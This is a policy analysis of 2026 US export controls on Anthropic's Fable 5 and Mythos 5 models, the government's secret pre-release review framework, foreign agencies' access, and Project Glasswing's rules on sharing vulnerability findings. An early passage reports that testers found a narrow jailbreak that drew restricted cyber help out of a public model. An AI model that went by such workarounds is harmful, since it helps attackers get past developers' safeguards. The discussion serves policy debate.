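By then Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, alongside the less restricted Mythos 5. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national in any country access to either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, and even Anthropic's foreign employees.

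The letter was an "is-informed" letter, with which Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. Using one to restrict a commercial AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

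- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A section of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The reason given in the letter matched the second ground. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, repeats a Reuters report that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

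A report about Fable 5's safeguards had alarmed officials. Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If that is right, anyone who learned the workaround could have used Mythos without passing Anthropic's checks on applicants. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

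Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguished between two kinds of jailbreak, or way around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and no tester had found one. A narrow jailbreak gets some forbidden help in particular circumstances, and Anthropic said every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to that. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

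Outsiders who took a public position mostly agreed with the company. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the directive, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and concluded that the testers had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Their support carries some weight, but it doesn't fully answer the officials' concern, because attackers can ask the same questions. The two sides may have looked at the same output and disagreed about who was likely to receive it.

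Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide, including American defenders who were using them to repair code. Its other models stayed available.

### Partial authorisation and release

Commerce eased its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

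This fits the reported concern, even though Mythos was the less restricted model and Fable had safeguards for the public. Anthropic knew who its Mythos users were and could limit their number, whereas Fable was open to hundreds of millions of people and relied on safeguards that officials no longer trusted.

Lutnick's letter also used "trusted partner" more strictly than the executive order did. Under Section 3 of the order, a developer and the government choose trusted partners together in a voluntary scheme, but the letter made the government's consent a legal condition of access.

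On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In a letter that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW reported, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported for Fortune that Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the past two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests, a phrase broad enough to cover much more than a flaw in a safeguard.

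### Whether access to a model is an export

Commerce withdrew the directive before any court is known to have ruled on it, and its legal basis remains doubtful because Anthropic had not shipped anything. When a user in Canada types a question, the model runs on Anthropic's rented computers and sends back an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the problem in detail.

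Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But the exporter must "release" technology or source code, and someone who uses Fable never sees its source code, its design or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 2016, Commerce's export bureau explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau had told cloud-computing companies in three published opinions that remote use of their software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The bill suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

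The government could reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, then giving the answers might count as releasing it. In response, the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. It would be odd to treat the laborious copying of a model more strictly.

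The order was also broader than the stated threat. The military intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign national, including citizens of close US allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support to the fear of foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

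Unlike lawyers who thought the government would lose, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged its legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This approach would avoid the argument about release, but the letter targeted the models as a whole and named no such item.

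Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Other developers therefore cannot be sure whether Commerce could impose similar controls on them.

### GPT-5.6 and the approval of customers

OpenAI was the first to face that uncertainty with a new model. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview. Sam Altman told his followers that the change was "bad news". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that the preview was for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

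Reports differ on how closely the government controlled the list. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the recipients as trusted entities that the federal government had vetted, which would mean that officials approved each client. OpenAI's statement doesn't establish this, because a company can share a list of names without letting officials reject any of them. Officials may have checked each name, but the public record shows only that they asked for a small group and knew who was in it.

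The approval of the general release is better documented. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. No statute required OpenAI to wait for approval, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

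### A framework that outsiders cannot read

That repeatable process was due by 1 August. On 3 August, the White House said officials had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

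The next day, staff went through the framework with companies in Washington. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people at or close to those meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
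- During the review, developers must store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access to it and keep detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single agency controls it.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

The exclusion of open models is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the review. Officials who find a problem after release can have a closed model switched off, as Anthropic's experience had just shown, but a review before release is their only chance to stop an open-weight model. The framework reportedly also makes clear that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Excluding open models does spare American open-source developers a burden that Chinese rivals such as Z.ai would not carry, but it also means that a defender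 who gets a covered model early may be preparing for attacks that use an open model the government never reviewed.

Little information about the framework has become public since August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two should not count as independent criticisms. Without an official list of covered models, outsiders depend on what each company chooses to disclose.

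The joint review of applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access is the clearest sign of joint selection in practice, and it resembles what Section 3 describes. However, most defenders who apply to Anthropic or OpenAI do not need that tier.

The government's ability to test models has come under strain. The Commerce Department's testing centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will politicise the centre's findings, while others think that being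 closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The name follows his 29 September instruction that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

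For now, the Force's main task is to write a report. Clayton said it would have 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, as the Wall Street Journal described it, the Force is also to review how the government learns about breaches and hacks involving AI, and to propose ways to improve the government's response under existing powers.

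Trump's announcement gave the Force no stated power to designate models, choose trusted partners or grant export licences. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no role for it in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies had signed with Trump in September. Formally, the NSA director still decides which models are covered, and Commerce still controls exports.

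The Force could have more influence than its formal powers suggest, because it brings senior officials together under the White House and may recommend changes to the whole arrangement. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief to lead it shows that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy.

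### Licensing by another name

Critics, including the left-leaning think tank the Center for American Progress, say the government's separate steps add up to a licensing system, which the administration denies having. Officials set a secret standard, influence who gets a model early and signal when the public may have it. Each step is voluntary, but a developer that refuses knows what happened to Anthropic. Conner worries about favouritism. An administration that picks trusted partners in secret could give a powerful model to one political party before an election and withhold it from the other, or delay one company's release to help a competitor. He does not claim that either has happened.

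Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects more to how the government acted than to licensing itself. In June, officials acted after the model's release, based on another company's report, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. A licensing authority would at least have had to say in advance what a model must not be able to do. Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon made matters worse, because outsiders could not tell whether officials were motivated by safety or by dislike of the company.

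The case for giving the government some power of this kind is strong, and most critics accept it. A model that can break into well-protected systems may be dangerous as soon as it is released, and Congress had given officials no power designed to stop it. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the US lacks a trusted way to evaluate such models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Officials who learn of a hole in a safeguard therefore have few options between quiet pressure and a worldwide shutdown.

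"Licensing" describes some of these events better than others. It is accurate for the 18 days in June when Anthropic needed an actual licence. It fits GPT-5.6 less clearly, because OpenAI agreed to a request and might have refused. The framework since August is harder still to judge while its terms are secret and no developer is known to have tested what happens after a refusal. The order's disclaimer doesn't settle whether the word applies, because it limits only what Section 3 authorises and leaves Commerce's export powers untouched.

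Some lawmakers want to make the review openly compulsory. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before deployment, along with information about their training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying. The bill would give the government more formal power than it has now, but it would also let a company deploy its model if the government missed the deadline, which the June order does not promise.

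## How access is decided for other countries

A foreign government or company needs an invitation from the developer to use a restricted American model, and the US government can stop the developer from providing access. Anthropic can end a participant's access at its own discretion. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it can require a licence for every foreign user overnight. A bank in Frankfurt could meet all of Anthropic's security requirements and still lose access because of a private letter from Commerce to Anthropic.

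For Specialized Access, which Anthropic and US officials review jointly, a foreign grid operator would have to satisfy both at once.

### Britain's head start

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation of Mythos Preview less than a week after Anthropic announced the model. Around the same time, POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contact with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The talks had given the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but no chance to test it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

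AISI could therefore measure how far Mythos Preview got in a simulated attack, and say that it was unsure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The BSI had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI chose to tell it.

The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to technical capacity. AISI has £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff, and researchers hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had already tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch. The nearest EU equivalent, the European Commission's AI Office, supervises developers of general-purpose models. It had more than 125 staff, but it had unfilled leadership posts the previous autumn, and its rigid pay scales made it hard to hire from industry.

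### ENISA's invitation, exclusion and admission

In late May, after talks in San Francisco, Anthropic offered ENISA access. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, but the two sides had not agreed on terms, according to *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* on the Slovak news site Info.sk. One open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would gain in return. Any agency that uses a hosted model has this problem, because it has to send the code it wants checked to computers it doesn't control.

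Techzine reported that, after the export directive of 12 June, ENISA learned it could no longer have access to Mythos Preview, while some of the roughly 200 participants in Project Glasswing kept theirs. Dragos, a US industrial security company, was one of those that kept access. The directive did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview, so its wording alone doesn't explain why ENISA lost its place. Anthropic did not publish its criteria, but it may have expected officials to object to any new foreign user. It may also have found it easier to withdraw an offer than to cut off an organisation that was already using the model.

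Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, but ENISA waited another ten weeks for access. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, describes months of dispute over the type and scope of ENISA's access. The US restrictions complicated the talks, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after Washington eased the restrictions.

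On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts this three months after selected partners received the same model. Anthropic had already moved on to Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. One unnamed source in the Bloomberg report said AISI did not get it either.

### What explains who gets in

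Testing expertise is the best explanation for who got access in April. Anthropic gave the model to AISI, a government institute that had tested many others, while agencies without that record got conversations or nothing. But expertise does not explain why AISI reportedly went without Mythos 5.1 in September, since it was presumably no worse at testing models by then.

Britain also belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, along with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but some evidence suggests that membership did not decide the first list. Info.sk names AISI as the only recipient outside the United States, and a list based on membership would probably have included a Canadian or Australian agency too. This evidence is weak because Anthropic did not name most of the first participants. The June directive is better evidence, since it covered every foreign national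 and did not exempt British ones.

For companies, the location of important software matters more. On 2 June, Anthropic added organisations from more than 15 countries, chosen according to how much damage an attack on their code could do. By that test, a German manufacturer of industrial controllers has a stronger claim to access than the German agency that warns people about flaws in them. This could explain why foreign companies joined Glasswing while the EU's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating.

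Anthropic did not list the countries, so the announcement doesn't show whether Japan or any lower-income country was among them. A country that buys nearly all its critical software from abroad would have few candidates under this criterion. It could still benefit from foreign vendors' patches, but its government would learn about the flaws when everyone else did.

The American power to forbid access matches what happened much better than other governments' legal power to demand it. ENISA's offer fell through within days of the directive. Britain got access first, though it had no law comparable to the EU's binding AI law, and the EU waited five months.

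The public evidence suggests that a government body was invited early because of its expertise, and that most companies were invited because of their critical code. They can use those invitations only if the US permits it. These conclusions rest on a few cases, and nobody outside Anthropic and the US government has seen the reasons for any individual decision.

### What the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand

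Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview on the market. A release would have brought binding obligations. The Decoder points out that the Commission's guidelines make this less clear-cut. A developer can count as having placed a model on the EU market even if it only uses the model internally, provided that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. In April the Commission said it was still examining the legal implications.

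Once the Act applies to a model, Article 91 lets the Commission request documentation and other information from the developer. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can request access to it through an API, the connection that other programs use, or by other technical means. The Commission can also request source code and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, almost four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

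The Act can give the Commission access to a model, but only for supervision. The AI Office may test a model to check whether its developer is complying with the law, if the office lacks enough information to tell, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. Article 92 does not entitle ENISA or hospitals to scan hospital software with the model.

US law could also limit this power in practice. If it prohibited the access that the Commission demanded, the developer would have to break one of the two laws or stop selling in Europe. The Commission could fine the developer, but that would not make the US government license the access.

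Anthropic's public Fable models have probably strengthened the Commission's position. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so Anthropic would find it harder to argue that the model is not on the market. It could still claim that the less restricted version is a separate product. The Commission credited ENISA's access to "constructive engagement", which suggests negotiation rather than a formal demand. But ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, and Anthropic's negotiators would have known about those powers.

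### The sovereignty argument

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft article from the University of Surrey, argue that access to leading AI models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They begin with how useful these models are becoming to attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, but a country's defenders have reason to want tools that improve at a similar pace.

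They then argue that the June directive demonstrated a dependency that had been theoretical. Foreign users lost the models without notice, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy. The US had published no criteria for the restriction and at first exempted no allies. Meanwhile, attackers could still misuse ordinary accounts or download open-weight models. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while still facing attacks that use similar ones.

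Few countries can respond by building a national model, according to the article. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models. The computing cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws roughly 5 megawatts.

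Richer countries have the same problem. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but still depends on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China. Japan funds selected domestic models as a fallback while staying in global supply chains. Kenya uses its geothermal power to attract data centres built with foreign partners. None of these programmes would replace Mythos if the United States withdrew it.

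Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper kinds of control. A government can run models it already holds on domestic computers for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It can adapt an open model to its own language for single-digit millions, and fund a testing institute for tens of millions a year. They also recommend that operators of critical infrastructure have at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight fallback that they regularly practise switching to.

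One proposal is for countries that produce the leading models to adopt structured access, under which national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied states would keep priority access even when the producing country's government restricts everyone else. If this had been in place in June, ENISA, a Danish grid operator and a firm helping a hospital recover from an attack could have kept using the model when the general public lost access. The exemption that Commerce granted on 26 June was similar, but the organisations it approved for Mythos 5 were American.

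Under the proposal, governments would encourage AI companies to build these schemes, but a company's scheme cannot stop Commerce from sending another letter. Protection against that would have to come from the assurances that the article advises dependent states to negotiate, including published criteria, consultation before a restriction and exemptions for allies.

Governments would also have to agree on who counts as an ally. A US export rule issued in January 2025 gave preferential access to 18 countries and annoyed allies that it put in a lower group. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect.

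Even a written promise might not reassure other governments. The article compares AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. If governments distrust American assurances about AI in the same way, they may spend heavily on duplicate systems that still lag behind.

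Critics could reply that June was an exception, because the controls lasted only 18 days, there was commercial pressure to reopen access, and ENISA eventually got a model without a treaty. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse tools once they have tried them, though they admit that they are generalising from one episode. The evidence for the dependency is strong, much stronger than the evidence that Washington will repeat the restriction. But a hospital or power company needs a backup even if another cutoff is unlikely.

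### The security case for a small circle

There are good reasons to keep the number of foreign users low. In June Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. Careful selection of users took the place of such safeguards. Each new agency also adds accounts that an attacker could steal, and US officials have less power to investigate a leak abroad.

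Some cyber agencies also have close ties to spy agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. A government that receives a powerful flaw-finding model for defence may be tempted to use it against other countries. The US government has the same conflict with the NSA.

These reasons support restricting access by trustworthiness and need, but not by nationality alone. A rule based only on nationality would exclude a well-protected French power company and admit a careless American one. Limiting access to a small group also provides less protection as outsiders obtain similar models, so the capability of open-weight models matters to both sides of the argument.

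### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model that an agency has already downloaded would survive a foreign cutoff, and the agency can remove safeguards that get in the way of checking an exploit. The drawback is lower capability, which AISI and its US counterpart measured in July with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

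| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control of code execution, 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference. A vetted defender with a less restricted version might see most of the measured difference.

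After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, outside estimates of the lag still ranged from about four to seven months. A lag that long is tolerable for reviewing code, sorting logs or deciding which patches to install first, but less so for quickly proving that a flaw is exploitable.

Anyone who downloads the weights also needs the hardware to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, more than a small water company could buy or manage. A national computing centre could run the model for many such companies, but the government would have to build it before a crisis.

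Future open models may be harder to get or less useful. In July there were reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and other companies responded with a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. China has also proposed export restrictions, and some Chinese developers have already weakened their models' offensive skills. A government that keeps its own copy of an existing model avoids a sudden cutoff, but the copy will fall further behind the models attackers use.

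ENISA appears to be examining this option. The Turkish technology site Webtekno reports in *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı* that the agency's director, Juhan Lepassaar, confirmed it had tested Chinese open-weight models on its own secure systems. The agency has not said which models. According to Webtekno, the computers had no internet connection, which keeps sensitive data away from the developer. Working offline does not rule out hidden weaknesses in the model, such as a tendency to write unsafe code, so the agency still has to check for them.

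### Where Europe and other allies stand in late 2026

ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, according to the French technology site BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The EU is better off than in April, when its agencies had almost no view of these models. But the access announced in September covered only one agency and, in Anthropic's case, an older model, Mythos 5. By November Anthropic had also replaced that model's successor, Mythos 5.1.

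The European Commission wants a more permanent arrangement. In its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July, it promises to develop, with ENISA, a European blueprint for secure access to advanced AI. The blueprint should help both public and private organisations, according to CADE's *European Commission presents action plan on cybersecurity and AI*. The Commission also promises a secure platform where organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport can test AI tools.

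None of this obliges an American developer to take part. The law firm REVERA's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan* notes that the plan creates no new legal obligations and only sets out how the Commission will apply existing laws. The Commission also plans to build an EU capacity for evaluating models to support the AI Office, but CADE reports that it should become operational only in 2027. Until then, the Commission may have a legal right to test a model but too few people who can do it well.

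Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has adopted much of the sovereignty argument. On 30 November she said that if Europe relied on foreign AI, its progress would be "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. She pointed to seven planned "gigafactories", large computing centres where companies could train advanced models in Europe, though the chips for them will still come from abroad.

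Britain has the stronger testing institute, but it has no guaranteed access either. The June shutdown affected British users along with everyone else, and AISI's reported exclusion from Mythos 5.1 suggests that early access to one model does not guarantee access to the next.

Repairs would also remain slow even with better access. According to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), 45% of the IT service providers surveyed for ENISA's latest assessment took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. These companies run computers for other organisations, so if ENISA found a flaw in December and the vendor released a patch the same week, some of those organisations could still be exposed in March.

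## What participants may tell outsiders

A hospital without access to a restricted model can still benefit if someone with access warns it about a flaw in software they both use. For the first five weeks of Project Glasswing, participants' agreements with Anthropic mostly kept such warnings inside the programme. Anthropic loosened the terms in May 2026, so participants may now warn outsiders but don't have to.

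### Why the findings stayed inside

According to Anthropic's account in CNA's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, partners feared that attackers would target them and asked for assurances before they would share sensitive findings. Anthropic therefore put confidentiality protections into its agreements to supply Mythos.

Both concerns make sense. With a list of unrepaired flaws in a bank's systems, a thief would know where to start. Attackers who learn that a company is a member can infer that it probably has such a list, and that a stolen login there might give them access to Mythos itself. When Anthropic announced the model in April, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had discovered were still unpatched, according to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Latta.

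It is harder to say how tightly the terms bound the partners. Anthropic's spokesperson said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (nondisclosure agreement), only clauses in the general contract. Breaking those clauses would still have been a breach of contract, so the distinction probably mattered little in practice. The launch announcement had said partners would share information with each other "to the extent they're able". The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes findings as going to Anthropic rather than to other defenders. But Quartz (2026) reports that large banks with access had also been passing findings to community and regional banks, which suggests the restrictions had gaps or exceptions.

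The original terms let companies repair their own products. While those terms were still in force, Mozilla shipped fixes for 271 Firefox vulnerabilities on 21 April, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. A company that finds a flaw in a service only it runs can fix it for every customer, so outsiders lose little by not hearing about it. The restriction mattered more for software that a partner had bought or borrowed, because thousands of other organisations might be running the same code.

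### The objection and the May revision

Representative Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat who later co-sponsored the bill for compulsory model reviews, made this argument in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which his office reprinted in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He wrote that a large hospital or utility that uses Mythos and finds a flaw in its systems, for example, should be able to tell smaller organisations that rely on similar software, since many of them will never get the model or could not afford to use it. He accepted that recipients should go through "an appropriate vetting process". He also asked OpenAI to give participants in Trusted Access for Cyber the same freedom, and wanted no developer to use a contract to keep critical findings from the Department of Homeland Security or the intelligence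 agencies.

On 18 May, Reuters reported that Anthropic had revised its position and would now generally let partners say that they belonged to Glasswing and share findings, best practices, tools and code from the programme. According to CNA's copy of the report, they could share these with other companies' security staff, trade associations, public authorities, the maintainers of open-source software, journalists and anyone else. All sharing remained subject to the norms of responsible disclosure, an older name for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Quartz explains that, in practice, partners must leave adequate time for patching and withhold details that somebody could use in an attack.

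Gottheimer's office credits his letter with the change. The timing makes that doubtful, at least for the public version of the letter, which appeared on the same day as the news. American Banker reports that Anthropic had told partners about the new terms in the preceding days. According to The Next Web, financial regulators had also been pressing privately for findings to be shared more widely. Anthropic had several reasons to change the terms, and outsiders can't tell which mattered most.

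The new permission was in one way broader than the congressman's request. He wanted participants to be able to tell known and trusted organisations after some vetting, whereas Anthropic's list included the press and came with no published vetting process. Like his request, the permission allowed participants to share information but did not require them to.

### What remained up to the partners

Partners may share information "at their own discretion". JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so American Banker focuses on what the change means for small banks. Suppose JPMorganChase finds a flaw in payment software that a community bank in Ohio also uses. It has some reason to warn the smaller bank, because banks send each other money and a break-in at one can cause losses at another. But a warning takes up the time of people already busy with repairs, reveals that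 JPMorganChase was exposed, and may annoy the supplier. Someone also has to decide which of several thousand small banks can be trusted to keep the flaw secret.

The disclosure norms narrow the permission further. If the payment software has no patch yet, they favour telling the supplier privately and waiting. The community bank then hears about the flaw when everybody else does, unless it can take a precaution in the meantime that doesn't reveal the flaw, such as switching off the affected feature. Once the patch is out, a direct warning is much safer and can still help, because a small bank then knows which of that month's hundred updates to install first.

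Partners can share methods much more freely than findings. On the day of the Reuters report, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published an account of its work with Mythos Preview. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* quotes Cloudflare's security chief as saying that the model could now chain minor bugs, which would normally sit in a backlog, into one serious exploit. He invited other teams doing similar work to compare notes. Other security teams can use that lesson to reconsider their own backlogs, and it reveals no holes in Cloudflare's network. Four days later, Anthropic offered qualifying customers the instructions and scanning setup that it and its partners had built.

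Commentators disagreed about how much the revision achieved. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* argues that letting partners contact affected companies directly avoids a bottleneck, since Anthropic would otherwise have to pass on every warning. The Next Web replies that outsiders still depend on the 40 to 50 organisations inside the programme, and that the new rules extend those organisations' influence instead of widening access. Warnings can travel faster, but a company outside the programme has no right to receive one and no way of knowing that it missed one.

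Secrecy also makes the programme's results hard to check. Anthropic's update of 22 May gave totals and a few examples. The company said it could not fully describe its partners' findings without putting users at risk. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

Anthropic was already using a partial remedy. At launch, it published cryptographic hashes of many unpatched flaws and promised to reveal the specifics after a fix. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can practically work out the document from the string, but once the document is public, anyone can check that the string matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written down that flaw by 7 April, but until the details come out, outsiders cannot use the hash to tell whether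 the flaw is serious or even real.

In October, Glasswing's members moved into the Cyber Verification Program. The program's guide classifies participants' independent bug hunting and coordinated disclosure as internal use, which Anthropic allows at every tier. A participant who finds a flaw in someone else's software can therefore report it without further permission.

### How the risk of a leak grows with membership

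The case for secrecy rests on the idea that each additional person who knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely. A toy calculation shows how fast the risk grows. Suppose that n organisations know about one unpatched flaw, and that each has the same probability p of leaking it before the patch, independently of the others. The chance that a given organisation keeps the secret is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

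1 − (1 − p)^n

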